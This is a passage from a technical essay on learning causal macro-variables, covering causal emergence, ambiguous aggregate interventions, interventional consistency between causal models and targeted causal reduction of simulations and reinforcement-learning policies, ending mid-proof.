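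Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defends this by comparing a system to a noisy communication channel. A sender can get more information through by using some signals more often than others. The *channel capacity* is the most information that any choice of signals can get through, which is 1 bit for the four-state system. Hoel restricts the choice to distributions that are uniform over the groups of some partition, and calls the maximum under this restriction the system's *causal capacity*. A post in Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, describes macro-level descriptions as encodings that add error correction to causal relationships. But an experimenter could reach the same 1 bit without merging any states, by choosing state 4 half the time.

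### Learning the grouping by training

Maximising effective information directly requires a table of transition probabilities and a comparison of partitions, whose number grows as the Bell numbers do. Zhang and Liu (2022), in *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, avoid both by training neural networks on a record of how the system changes over time.

Zhang and Liu's method represents each micro-state as a list of p numbers. An invertible network, which can run backwards without losing information, converts the list into p other numbers, and the method keeps only the first q as the macro-state. A second network predicts the next macro-state. To predict the next micro-state from this, the method fills the discarded places with random noise and runs the first network backwards. Training minimises the prediction error. Zhang and Liu repeat this for every q and choose the one with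 the highest effective information per dimension. They therefore use prediction error to shape the grouping, and effective information only to choose how many numbers to keep.

In one experiment, a system moved at random among seven states, or stayed in an eighth if it started there. Effective information is 0.54 bits for the eight separate states and 1 bit after merging the seven. The method was trained on simulated transitions and did best with q = 1, which represents each state by a single number. These numbers formed two clusters, one for the first seven states and one for the eighth, although nobody had specified the number of groups. The seven states have identical effects, so the causal partition consists of the same two groups. The experiment therefore shows that training can find a grouping, but not that effective information is a better criterion for choosing one.

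The successor, NIS+, maximises effective information during training while keeping the prediction error below a limit (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*). It gives more weight to observations of rare macro-states, to imitate uniform interventions. It also trains a network to infer each macro-state from the next one, since effective information is high only when one can recover causes from their effects.

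Yang and colleagues applied NIS+ to brain scans of 830 people watching the same film clip, with the activity of 100 brain regions as the micro-state. Effective information per dimension was highest when the macro-state was a single number, which depended mainly on visual areas, but a macro-state of 27 numbers gave better predictions. They suggest that the model with 27 numbers was overfitting, meaning it had learned accidental features of its training data. This explanation is unconvincing because they measured the errors on 30 people whose scans were not in the training data, and overfitting normally makes predictions on new data worse. The conclusion that one number can represent the activity depends on preferring effective information to accuracy.

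### Scoring the layers of a neural network

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), Marrow, Michaud and Hoel used effective information to score neural networks without grouping activations into macro-variables. They set a layer's inputs to uniformly random values, measured the mutual information between these inputs and the layer's outputs, and tracked how it changed during training. The score describes the connections between layers without reference to any data set. But most random combinations of activations would never arise from a real input, so the score may depend largely on how the network responds to activations that don't occur in use.

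Zhang and Liu derive a formula for the score of a whole network whose inputs range uniformly from −L to L and whose outputs contain Gaussian noise. The score rises with the average of ln|det J|, where J is the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to the inputs and its determinant measures how far the network spreads nearby inputs apart. The score also rises without limit as L grows, so Zhang and Liu compare two descriptions by the difference in their scores per dimension, in which L cancels out. The formula gives a score of about zero if the determinant is zero everywhere. This is wrong for a network that outputs its first input twice and ignores its second, because the determinant is zero but the output still reveals the first input almost completely.

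Later work uses the measure to train networks that perform better in unfamiliar conditions. Yang and colleagues simulated an epidemic and withheld all training data in which a third or less of the population was still susceptible. NIS+ then predicted the full range of conditions more accurately than the other networks they tried. These included ordinary and autoencoder networks trained with the same reweighting, so the advantage over them probably comes partly from the invertible design of NIS+.

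### The dispute over uniform interventions

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution comes from the analyst, not the system. If something sets the four-state system to state 4 only one time in a hundred, each intervention conveys 0.08 bits, whether or not states are merged. The channel capacity shows which signals would work best, but does not describe a sender who uses others. In their view, Hoel's theory likewise identifies potential causal emergence, and whether a system realises it is an empirical question. Hoel had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that an experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that natural inputs may sometimes have the required distribution.

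A further objection is that the score can merge states with different effects. Eberhardt and Lee give an example with three states:

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging states 1 and 2 raises effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so Hoel's criterion favors merging them. Merging the outcomes as well removes much of the difference between the two states' transition probabilities, but the merged state still has no single effect, because the chance of staying in the merged group is 0.8 from state 1 and 0.9 from state 2.

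Eberhardt and Lee then change the first row to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the criterion no longer merges the two states. This is odder than they point out, because both states now have exactly a 0.9 chance of staying in the merged group, so merging them would create no ambiguity. The criterion keeps them separate because merging would lower effective information from 0.761 to 0.758 bits, even though it merged them in the earlier case, where the merger was ambiguous.

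The best grouping can also depend on how often someone observes the system. In another three-state example, Eberhardt and Lee show that merging two states increases effective information when the system is observed at every step, but not when it is observed at every second step. Both states have a 0.5 chance of moving to the third, so the merged description is exact over any number of steps. The result changes because calculating effective information imposes a new uniform distribution at whatever moment the analyst chooses as the start.

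Eberhardt and Lee would base macro-variables on the effects of interventions alone, without a distribution over the interventions. The outcome then determines the level of detail. Predicting exactly where a penalty kick will cross the goal line may require a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether to dive left or right can use a coarse one. Eberhardt and Lee accept that one should also merge states with very similar effects, which again requires a tolerance.

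Yang and colleagues present their limit on prediction error as an answer to these objections. The limit rules out groupings that discard too much of the information needed to predict the micro-state. But NIS+ still reweights its data to imitate uniform interventions, so the objection to the uniform distribution still applies.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of emergence should not depend on the assumptions behind effective information. The revised theory builds on *determinism*, which is high if each state has a predictable effect, and *specificity*, which is high if different states have different effects. Hoel adds the two and subtracts 1 to get a score between 0 and 1. This score equals the mutual information between cause and effect divided by log₂ n, the largest value that mutual information can take for n states. Hoel also considers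 a version based on how sufficient and how necessary causes are for their effects.

With this division, the four-state system scores 0.81/2 = 0.41 before merging and 1/1 = 1 afterwards. Even if the experimenter keeps the three-to-one ratio of interventions, the merged system scores 0.81, so the gain no longer requires a change in the intervention distribution. This supports Hoel's claim that the new measure is more robust. Hoel still recommends uniform interventions at every level, arguing that nobody would weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved.

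The revision also handles a case that the original theory missed. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Merging each group into a single state leaves effective information at 1 bit, because the groups are the same size and merging does not change how often interventions set each one. But the revised theory's score rises from 0.33 to 1.

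With uniform interventions, the new score also favours the unambiguous merger, by 0.76 to 0.48, although effective information was lower for that merger. In the example with different observation intervals, the new score favours the same merger at both one step and two. It would also favour the ambiguous merger, but Hoel discards groupings whose dynamics are inconsistent with those of the micro-states, and a strict version of that check would exclude this merger.

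However, dividing by log₂ n favours coarse descriptions. For example, suppose a system has four states in two pairs, and at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches to the other state in the pair. Effective information is 1.53 bits for the four states and 1 bit for the two pairs, so the original criterion keeps all four states. Merging each pair raises the revised score from 0.77 to 1, although it loses about a third of the effective information. Hoel argues that there is no need to choose a single level. His theory uses a path of successive mergers from the micro-states upwards and measures what each level adds to the score, which here is 0.77 for the four states and 0.23 for the pairs. A researcher who wants one level can put the number of states back into the score.

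The credit each level receives depends on which path the researcher chooses, and Hoel leaves combining all the paths to later work. To avoid searching every grouping, Hoel suggests stopping once further mergers add very little.

In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) argue that the best grouping depends on the property one wants to improve and the constraints one imposes. Even with both fixed, several groupings may tie for best, and the best may be no improvement on the micro-level description. For models of change over time, they propose two checks on any grouping that maximises effective information. The macro-level model should reproduce how the groups actually evolve, and a macro-state should predict the micro-states it summarises to within a set accuracy. They advise fixing the permitted groupings and the constraints before the search begins, because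 otherwise a grouping could get the best score by discarding whatever would lower it.

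## When an intervention on a group has no single effect

Any grouping that tolerates small differences, or that is chosen by a score such as effective information, can put micro-states with different effects together. Setting the macro-variable is then an ambiguous manipulation, because the outcome depends on which micro-state the experimenter uses. Many quantities already in use, such as total cholesterol, have the same problem.

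### One total, two effects

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al.) gives a simplified example in which total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of LDL adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's risk and each unit of HDL subtracts 0.1.

| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
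|---|---|---|---|---|
| before any change | 120 | 50 | 170 | 10% |
| after a diet that raises LDL | 150 | 50 | 200 | 13% |
| after a diet that raises HDL | 120 | 80 | 200 | 7% |

Both diets set total cholesterol to 200, but one raises the risk of heart disease and the other lowers it. Rubenstein and colleagues use this to explain why some trials of diets that changed total cholesterol found that a higher total reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. Genetic studies and drug trials have since cast doubt on whether raising HDL protects the heart, but the effect of changing the total is ambiguous whenever LDL and HDL have different effects.

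In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt calls total cholesterol "over-aggregated" and notes that it would be a proper cause if LDL and HDL had the same effect. Calories may be over-aggregated too. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) count 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat, so 9 grams of carbohydrate and 4 grams of fat both provide 36 calories. These two portions belong in the same group if food affects body weight only through its calories. If the body handles fat differently, "eat 36 more calories" is an ambiguous manipulation.

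### Splitting the group

One remedy is to split each group until all its members have the same effect. If LDL ranges from 80 to 200 and HDL from 30 to 90, in whole units, there are 7,381 combinations and 181 possible totals. In this example, no two combinations with the same total carry the same risk, so splitting the totals puts every combination in its own group.

The causal partition is much simpler because it also merges combinations with different totals. An LDL of 150 with an HDL of 80 carries the same 10% risk as an LDL of 120 with an HDL of 50. The risk depends only on LDL minus HDL, which takes 181 values, as many as the total does. Finding this variable requires experiments that change LDL and HDL separately. It is the right variable for this outcome, but a disease that depended on LDL plus HDL would require the total.

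If the effects followed no such simple rule, there might be nearly as many groups as combinations. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) groups variables into clusters but keeps every combination of their values separate. It defines the effect of setting a cluster as the effect of setting every variable in it. This removes the ambiguity, but predicting the effect still requires specifying the value of every variable in the cluster.

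### Fixing how micro-states are drawn

Economists and managers often cannot replace quantities such as GDP or total sales with better ones. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, argue that it is infeasible in practice to use only aggregates that are free of ambiguity. They propose making the choice of micro-state part of the intervention. If q(i | c) is the chance of using micro-state i to set C to c, then

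P(Y | do(C = c)) = Σᵢ P(Y | man(i)) q(i | c),

where q(i | c) is zero for any micro-state outside the group. Simoes and colleagues' rule, which gives every member of a group the same chance, is one choice of q. Zhu and colleagues prefer the *natural macro-intervention*, which draws each micro-state as often as it occurs among naturally arising cases with that value of C.

Suppose three-quarters of the people in one country with a total of 200 have the 150–50 mix and the rest have the 120–80 mix. The natural macro-intervention then gives a risk of 0.75 × 13% + 0.25 × 7% = 11.5%. In a country with the opposite proportions, it gives 8.5%. Both risks are well defined, but neither applies to the other country.

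The natural choice simplifies prediction when nothing confounds the micro-state and the outcome. In that case, P(Y | man(i)) = P(Y | i), so the formula reduces to P(Y | C = c), and passive data on the macro-variables are enough to predict the effect without any model of the details. Carrying out the intervention may be harder. A shop with thousands of products, for example, would have to draw a sales figure for each from their joint distribution and then bring about those sales.

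The experimenter must still set the micro-state rather than wait for a suitable one to occur. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) considers the case where "setting" an aggregate only means waiting. In that case, a hidden cause that influences both the components and the outcome will make the aggregate appear to have an effect even if none of its components has one.

### How grouping can create or remove confounding

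Zhu and colleagues call two macro-variables C and Y confounded if P(Y | C = c) differs from P(Y | do(C = c)) for some value c. The second probability depends on q, so whether C and Y are confounded also depends on q.

Their example is a shop that sells two products and wants to know how total sales affect revenue. For illustration, suppose the products cost £1 and £5 and each sells an average of 100 units a day. Their daily sales vary independently, with variances of 300 and 100. The shop can raise total sales by ten in several ways.

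| How the shop raises total sales by ten | Average extra revenue |
|---|---|
| it keeps the mix that usually goes with each total | £20 |
| it sells more of both products in proportion | £30 |
| it sells more of the £5 product only | £50 |

The first row is the natural macro-intervention. Because sales of the cheap product vary more, they usually account for three-quarters of any increase in the total, which gives 7.5 × £1 + 2.5 × £5 = £20. Ordinary sales data show the same £20, so total sales and revenue look unconfounded. There is no hidden cause in this example, but a shop that adjusts only its sales of the £5 product finds £50 and wrongly concludes that total sales and revenue are confounded. The figures differ because sales of the cheap product normally rise with the total, but do not in this experiment.

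Grouping can also hide a real confounder. Suppose that everyone who buys a product at full price has come for a promotion and also buys one at half price. In ordinary data, each additional full-price sale goes with an average of £3 in revenue: £2 from the sale itself and £1 from the half-price item. If the shop increases full-price sales without changing the promotion and keeps the usual mix of products, the additional sales bring in an average of only £2 each, which reveals the confounding. But if it divides the additional sales equally between the two products, they bring in an average of £3 each, the same as in the ordinary data.

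If the shop varies the mix randomly by a suitable amount, it can match the whole distribution of revenue as well as its average. Zhu and colleagues show that, for linear models with normally distributed variables, this is possible if the variance of revenue on days with the same total is at least as large as the variance of the confounder's contribution. Here the variances are 2,700 and 700. Matching the distribution would be impossible if both products had the same full price, because the mix of full-price sales would not affect revenue. The promotion is still a common cause, and the choice of mix only compensates for it. Agreement between observation and experiment is therefore weak evidence against confounding if the experimenter was free to choose the mix.

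With a longer chain of causes, even the natural choice can be ambiguous. If advertising affects sales and sales affect profit, someone setting total sales could draw the mix from all days or only from days with the same advertising budget. Zhu and colleagues prove that both choices have the same effect on profit exactly when advertising doesn't help predict profit once total sales are known. Researchers can check this condition using only the totals.

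*Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) argues that even the direction of causation can depend on which actions are available. For example, a company might have two regions: a north where advertising determines sales, and a south where managers set the advertising budget according to sales. Someone who can intervene only in the north will find that average advertising affects average sales and not the reverse, while someone who can intervene only in the south will find the opposite.

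### Agreement for a chosen set of interventions

A third remedy is to require agreement only for the interventions that someone actually cares about. Rubenstein and colleagues make this precise for two complete causal models, one detailed and one simple. A *state map*, τ, turns each detailed state into a high-level state. An *intervention map*, ω, turns each permitted detailed intervention into a high-level one. The models have *interventional consistency* if

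τ(P_detailed under i) = P_simple under ω(i)

for every permitted intervention i. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the results. On the right, we translate the intervention and run the simple model. Both routes must give the same distribution.

Suppose that a company spends w₁ and w₂ on advertising in two towns, with sales of

z₁ = 3w₁ + 2w₂ and z₂ = w₁ + 2w₂.

Let τ average the budgets and average the sales, and let ω map any intervention that sets the two budgets to one that sets their average. Spending 10 in the first town and nothing in the second gives sales of 30 and 10, which average 20. Spending 10 in the second town and nothing in the first gives sales of 20 and 20, which also average 20. In general, average sales are (4w₁ + 4w₂)/2, so the simple model "average sales = 4 × average budget" is consistent with the detailed one, even though advertising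 in the first town affects each town's sales differently from advertising in the second.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If there are n causes and m outcomes, and each cause's effects on all the outcomes add up to the same number a, averaging gives a consistent model. They give the coefficient as a/m, which would be 2 here, but the correct value is an/m, which is 4, as Beckers and Halpern (2018) state in *Abstracting Causal Models*.

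If the second equation is instead z₂ = w₁ + 3w₂, spending 10 in the first town still gives average sales of 20, but spending it in the second gives 25, so the simple model fails. It works again, with a coefficient of 4.5, if we permit only interventions that give both towns equal budgets. We would also have to exclude running the model without an intervention, unless the budgets are normally equal.

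The definition has two further conditions. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that somebody could carry it out. The intervention map must also preserve order, so if one detailed intervention only adds to another, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts. Suppose a high-level variable counts how many of two bulbs are lit. Removing one bulb sets the count to 1, and removing the other as well sets it to 0. Removing the second bulb only adds to the first intervention in the detailed model, but in the high-level model it replaces the setting of 1 with 0, which violates the order condition.

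If the interventions are chosen poorly, the requirement rules out almost nothing. Beckers and Halpern compare a system in which one switch controls another with a system in which the two are independent. If the experimenter sets only the controlling switch in the first system, and always sets both switches alike in the second, each system is consistent with the other. They therefore propose stricter definitions in which the state map determines the intervention map. One of these, *strong abstraction*, also requires that every intervention the simple model describes be possible.

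A strict consistency requirement can exclude useful models. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, the low-level model describes a falling object by its mass, speed and height, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies but fixes neither, since speed and height can still vary. Under the state map, setting the mass therefore corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model, and consistency fails unless they rule out interventions on mass alone.

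### Approximate agreement

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern relax the requirement by counting the simple model as an approximate abstraction if the distance between the results of the two routes stays below a chosen limit. They consider both the worst case over all permitted interventions and an average weighted by each intervention's probability.

In the inconsistent version of the advertising example, the simple model with a coefficient of 4.5 predicts average sales of 22.5 for a total budget of 10. The true average is between 20 and 25, depending on how the company divides the money, so the largest possible error is 2.5. If the company divides the money equally nine times out of ten and otherwise spends it all in one town, the average error is 0.25.

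Averaging makes sense when a macro-variable is supposed to ignore rare cases. A commenter on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a forum post about Beckers and Halpern's work, gives the example of freezing half a room and burning the other half so that the room's average temperature stays the same. A theory of room temperature need not cover this case. But averaging requires weights for the possible micro-level interventions, and Zhu and colleagues doubt that practitioners could agree on them when there are so many interventions.

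### What the methods assume of the system

Whichever remedy a researcher chooses, learning macro-variables from experiments depends on several assumptions about the system.

Measurements that distinguish micro-states with different effects can reveal that an intervention on a group has no single effect. A laboratory that records only total cholesterol might still notice a problem if two diets produced the same total but different amounts of heart disease. If it always used the same diet, its results would be consistent and it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

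The experimenter must also be able to set the micro-state without directly changing anything else that affects the outcome. A diet that raises LDL may also raise blood pressure, and the experimenter would then attribute the effects of both to LDL. Some combinations of values may be impossible to set. Beckers and Halpern consider an image of 100 by 100 pixels, summarised by the number of black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. The two halves overlap, so if the upper half is entirely black, at least 2,500 pixels in the left half are black. No experiment can therefore set the two counts independently. Chalupka and colleagues expect physical constraints to restrict most experiments far more than they restrict image editing.

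Repeated trials are informative only if the system starts each one in the same condition and keeps behaving in the same way. A neuron may respond less to a picture it has just responded to, and a lamp's bulb may wear out. If the system changes like this while an experimenter tests the states in a fixed order, states with identical effects can end up in different groups. Randomising the order prevents a slow drift from favouring particular states, but it does not help if the effect of a state depends on the one before it. The micro-state then has to include some of the system's history. Trials are easier to control in artificial networks because an engineer can restore the same weights and inputs exactly, although the results may no longer hold after further training.

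As with the images for Algorithm 1, the interventions also have to cover the states that matter. If every trial had used a diet that raises LDL, higher total cholesterol would have looked harmful in all of them.

Some methods have additional requirements. Algorithm 1 requires similar micro-states to have similar effects. Some methods for finding several linked variables require an "anchor" for each variable, something in the data that belongs to that variable alone.

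### Activations that no input produces

Covering the states that matter is especially hard in neural networks, because an engineer can set far more activation patterns than the network ever produces on its own. For example, two units might, like u and v in the earlier example, both be on when an image contains a face and both be off otherwise. An engineer can also turn on either unit without the other, but training did not select for any particular response to those patterns.

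Suppose that on–on makes the network output "face", off–off makes it output "no face", and the two mixed patterns, which never occur in normal use, make it output "car". The causal partition of all four patterns has three groups. An experimenter who tests only the natural patterns finds two groups, which correctly describe the network's ordinary behaviour. But these tests always change both units together, so the experimenter cannot learn from them what each unit contributes.

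The choice of patterns depends on the question. Natural patterns are enough to predict what the network will do with familiar inputs. Predicting the effect of editing the network requires testing the patterns that the edit would create, whether or not they occur naturally. A weighted average over interventions still requires this choice. If the mixed patterns have zero weight, a simple model can make any prediction about them without affecting its score.

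Taking activations from real inputs makes an intervention more realistic, but not necessarily natural. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the values they take on another. Copying the first unit's activation from an image with a face into an image without one produces on–off, a combination that never occurs normally, even though each value does. The answer "car" would be a real effect of the intervention, but a poor guide to how the network normally recognises faces.

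It is also hard to show that a pattern never arises, because an unusual or deliberately chosen image may produce a pattern that a million test images did not. It is therefore safer to report results for natural and artificial patterns separately, and to say which inputs the researcher used to tell them apart.

### Where the variables of an agent come from

The choice of variables also matters when defining agents in causal terms. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* discusses *Discovering Agents*, a method for finding agents in a system by experiment. The method works out which variables affect which, then labels some as an agent's decisions and others as its utilities, the quantities the agent tries to increase. Roughly, a decision must respond to a change in the utility even when the utility can no longer affect anything further along. The method correctly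 finds two agents in a learning system where one part chooses actions and another evaluates them.

The post objects that the method starts with variables that already fit these labels. A real learning system is an enormous computation with no variable marked "utility". To work out what would happen if the utility changed, somebody has to decide which of the network's weights to edit, and how. The post proposes that the high-level model should be consistent with the underlying computation in Rubenstein and colleagues' sense. One commenter sees the problem as a main reason this style of causal modelling probably will not provide a good mathematical theory of agency. Another replies that the problem is more general, because any claim about what would happen "if X were the case" leaves open which version of X to consider.

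Grouping states by their effects answers part of the objection. Given a set of micro-states and an outcome, it constructs a variable that nobody has to guess, and every way of setting that variable to a given value has the same effect. But someone still has to choose the micro-states and the outcome, and nothing guarantees that the resulting groups will look like decisions or utilities. The method also needs several variables that an experimenter can set separately and a way to cut the influence of one on another, and a single causal partition provides neither.

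With a fixed rule for drawing micro-states, the method would give definite answers even for ambiguous variables, but those answers could depend on the rule. In the company with two regions, the direction of causation between the same two averages depended on where someone could intervene. *Discovering Agents* uses the direction of causation to identify agents, so two experimenters with access to different parts of a system could disagree about whether it contains an agent.

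## Learning a reduced causal model around one outcome

Interventional consistency can be used to test an existing simple model or to learn a new one. To learn one, a researcher intervenes on a detailed simulation many times, and a computer adjusts a small causal model until it responds to the interventions as the simulation does. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) presents a version of this method called *Targeted Causal Reduction*. The researcher first chooses one numerical outcome, and the method looks only for its causes. It suits scientific simulations with many continuous variables, such as models of the climate or the brain. *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023) applies interventional consistency to simulations of many interacting agents.

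### Pushing variables instead of setting them

A micro-level manipulation sets the system to a chosen state. Kekić and colleagues instead use *shift interventions*, which add a number to a variable but leave its usual causes in place:

Xₗ := fₗ(PAₗ, Uₗ) becomes Xₗ := fₗ(PAₗ, Uₗ) + iₗ.

A gust of wind shifts the speed of a rolling ball in this sense, because the new speed still depends on how fast the ball was already moving.

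Shifts are useful when an experimenter disturbs many variables at once. Take a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, in which each variable equals the one before it plus its own noise. If the experimenter sets all three X's, Y depends only on the value given to X₃, and the experiment provides no information about how the other two affect Y. If the experimenter shifts X₁ by 1, X₂ by 2 and X₃ by 3, all three shifts reach Y, which rises by 6. The experimenter can vary the shifts at random from run to run and separate their effects statistically.

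The pushes come from a distribution P(i) that the researcher chooses, often a normal distribution centred on zero. The method minimises the average error over this distribution, so common pushes affect the result more than rare ones. If no small model fits exactly, the method can find different causes when the researcher chooses a different P(i).

### Two maps and a small model

Let X be the list of detailed variables and i the list of pushes on them. The researcher supplies a formula for the outcome Y, such as the average speed of several objects at the end of a simulation. For each high-level cause Zₖ, the computer learns a state map and an intervention map, both of which are weighted sums:

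Zₖ = τₖ · X and jₖ = ωₖ · i.

The state map summarises the detailed variables in one number, and the intervention map converts all the detailed pushes into a single push jₖ on that number. The computer also learns the small model

Y = α₁Z₁ + … + αₙZₙ + β + R,

where R is noise. The causes do not influence one another, and no push acts on Y directly, so the model has to explain every change in Y through the causes. Each detailed variable should contribute to only one of them.

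The two maps can differ. In the chain, the best single cause is Z = X₃. The state map has weights (0, 0, 1), since X₁ and X₂ affect Y only through X₃. The intervention map has weights (1, 1, 1), since shifting any of the three variables changes X₃ by the same amount. If each link passed on half of a change, the intervention weights would be (¼, ½, 1).

### The consistency loss

The computer chooses the maps and the small model together by minimising

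L_cons = average over i of D( P̂ᵢ(Y, Z) ‖ P_ω₍ᵢ₎(Y, Z) ).

P̂ᵢ is the distribution of the outcome and the causes after we run the simulation with pushes i and summarise the result with the state map. P_ω₍ᵢ₎ is the small model's distribution under the corresponding high-level pushes. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the loss is zero only if the two distributions agree for almost every push.

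The loss splits into two parts. One is large if the pushes do not move the causes as the intervention map predicts. The other is large if the relation between the causes and Y changes with the pushes.

The chain illustrates both parts if the noise in each variable has variance 1. Suppose that Z = X₃ but the intervention map wrongly ignores X₁. A push of 2 on X₁ then moves Z by 2 in the simulation but not at all in the small model. Z has variance 3, so the divergence is 2²/(2 × 3 × ln 2) = 0.96 bits, all from the first part. Suppose instead that the method picks Z = X₁. A push of 2 on X₂ then raises Y by 2 without changing Z. The variance of Y for a given Z is also 3, so the divergence is again 0.96 bits, but all from the second part.

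This divergence is hard to estimate from samples if the distributions can have any shape. Kekić and colleagues therefore treat them as Gaussian, so the loss depends only on means, variances and covariances. They run the simulation under many interventions, calculate the loss, and adjust all the weights in small steps to reduce it.

### Keeping several causes apart

With more than one cause, a low consistency loss does not stop the causes from mixing. Kekić and colleagues add two terms, so that the computer minimises

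L_cons + η₁ L_overlap + η₂ L_balance,

where η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each term.

For each pair of causes, the overlap term calculates the cosine similarity between the absolute values of their weights in each of the two maps. The similarity is 0 if the causes share no detailed variables and 1 if the absolute values are proportional. On its own, this term would allow the method to put everything into one cause and leave the others empty, so the balance term discourages that. For each map, the balance term is √(Σ sₖ²) / Σ sₖ, where sₖ is the overall size of cause k's weights multiplied by its effect αₖ. With two causes, this is 1 if one of them has all the weight and about 0.71 if they are equal. The term therefore has a slight bias towards causes of similar size, even if one matters more.

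### When the reduction is unique

An explanation is less informative if a quite different one fits equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that there is only one reduction with a single cause and zero loss, apart from the scale of the cause, under the following conditions:

- Every detailed variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and the outcome is a weighted sum of detailed variables.
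- The variables that make up the outcome do not influence the candidate causes. The proof also requires their noise to be independent of the noise in the candidates. The candidates may have feedback loops or hidden common causes among themselves.
- The experimenter pushes every candidate. The pushes can come from a continuous distribution around zero. Alternatively, the experimenter can run the system without a push and with as many linearly independent combinations of pushes as there are candidates. For the three candidates in the chain, this means four conditions, each with enough runs to determine the distribution of results.

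The solution has a simple form when the outcome is a single variable. Let the vector a contain the direct effects of the candidates on Y, and let the matrix A contain their direct effects on each other. Then, up to scale,

τ = a and ω = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ a.

The state map lists the direct effects on the outcome, while the intervention map lists the total effects along all paths. In tests on random linear models, the learned weights converged to their theoretical values.

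The theorem also covers several causes. If n is the largest number of causes for which zero loss is possible, the reduction with n causes is unique up to their order and scale. This result requires that a variable's effects along different paths to Y do not cancel exactly.

The requirement to push every candidate is a real restriction. If nobody pushes X₃ in the chain, Z = X₂ and Z = X₃ both give zero loss, so the loss cannot be used to choose between them. X₃ predicts Y better, but X₂ is the one the experimenter has pushed.

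### Springs and a ball

In one test, Kekić and colleagues simulated four objects at the corners of a square, with springs between neighbours and nothing holding the system in place. The masses were 0.5, 0.83, 0.17 and 1.5. Each object started with a random velocity, and small random pushes changed its horizontal and vertical velocity at each time step. They recorded both velocities for each object at 21 time points, giving 4 × 2 × 21 = 168 values. The outcome was the speed of the system's centre of mass along the diagonal, and they asked for two causes.

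The method found two causes, the horizontal and vertical motion of the centre of mass. Within each cause, an object's weight was proportional to its mass. This is correct because the springs pass momentum between the objects without changing the total. A push of a given size therefore changes the motion of the centre of mass about nine times as much when applied to the heaviest object as when applied to the lightest. Without the overlap and balance terms, the causes mixed, and horizontal velocities near the end of the simulation appeared in both.

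The division into two causes depends partly on the directions in which the researchers recorded velocities. If they had recorded them along the diagonal and at right angles to it, only the diagonal velocities would have affected the outcome, and one cause would have been enough. Another simulation had two separate groups of four equal masses, with horizontal speed as the outcome. The method identified the two groups as the causes and ignored all vertical motion.

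The individual objects move in a complicated way, but their centre of mass obeys a linear law, which makes this an easy case for weighted sums. In a second, less favourable system, a ball starts on the left of two valleys separated by a hump, and friction eventually brings it to rest in one of them. The pushes changed the ball's velocity at each of 101 time points, and the outcome indicated where it ended up. The learned cause depended mainly on the ball's velocity and position around the time it either crosses the hump or falls back. The ball's position just before the end would have been a better predictor, but by then a small push can no longer change the outcome.

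### From simulations to trained policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The learned rule for choosing actions, called the *policy*, is usually a neural network, and the reward alone does not explain why it succeeds or fails. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) treats each run of the policy as a causal system. The outcome is the total reward, and the candidate causes are the states of the environment and the policy's actions over time. The method adds a small random number δAₜ to each action before it takes effect.

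The pushes need to be strong enough for their effects to stand out from the noise, but weak enough that the policy still behaves as it normally does. Kekić and colleagues measured the reward at different strengths and chose the strength at which it just began to fall noticeably.

Weighted sums are too simple for many control problems. An arm may need to be in a middle position at a certain moment, with lower rewards on either side, and a straight line cannot express that. The new method therefore allows curved maps. For the control tasks, the state map has the form

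τ(X) = Σⱼ Σₜ Σₖ wⱼₜₖ exp(−(Xⱼₜ − μⱼₖ)² / 2σⱼ²),

where Xⱼₜ is the value of variable j at time t. Each exponential is a bump centred on one possible value μⱼₖ, and the computer learns how much each bump adds to or subtracts from the cause. The intervention map has the same form. A person can read the result as a set of heat maps, one per variable, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other. The small model is still a straight line, Y = αZ + β + R, with a single cause.

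Since the map adds up separate contributions, it cannot represent variables that matter only in combination. It would fail on the panel of switches, where the lamp depends on whether a and b differ.

Another problem with flexible maps is that they can score well on the consistency loss while giving Z a distribution with several peaks, because the loss compares only averages, variances and covariances. Kekić and colleagues add a penalty for departures from a normal distribution. In simulated tests, the penalty helped most when the pushes were weak compared with the system's own noise.

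### Uniqueness with curved maps

The uniqueness theorem for nonlinear maps assumes that each candidate is some function of its causes, plus noise, plus any push. It also assumes that the noise in the candidates is independent of the noise in the outcome's variables, and that the high-level cause has a nonzero effect. Under these assumptions, if a reduction is exactly consistent for every possible push on all the candidates, it is the only such reduction, up to rescaling and added constants.

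The proof supposes that two state maps both fit. After any push, the average of Z has to match the average of Y, so both maps must give the same average. Let d(u) be the difference between the two maps when the noise takes the value u, and let p be the density of the noise. Then

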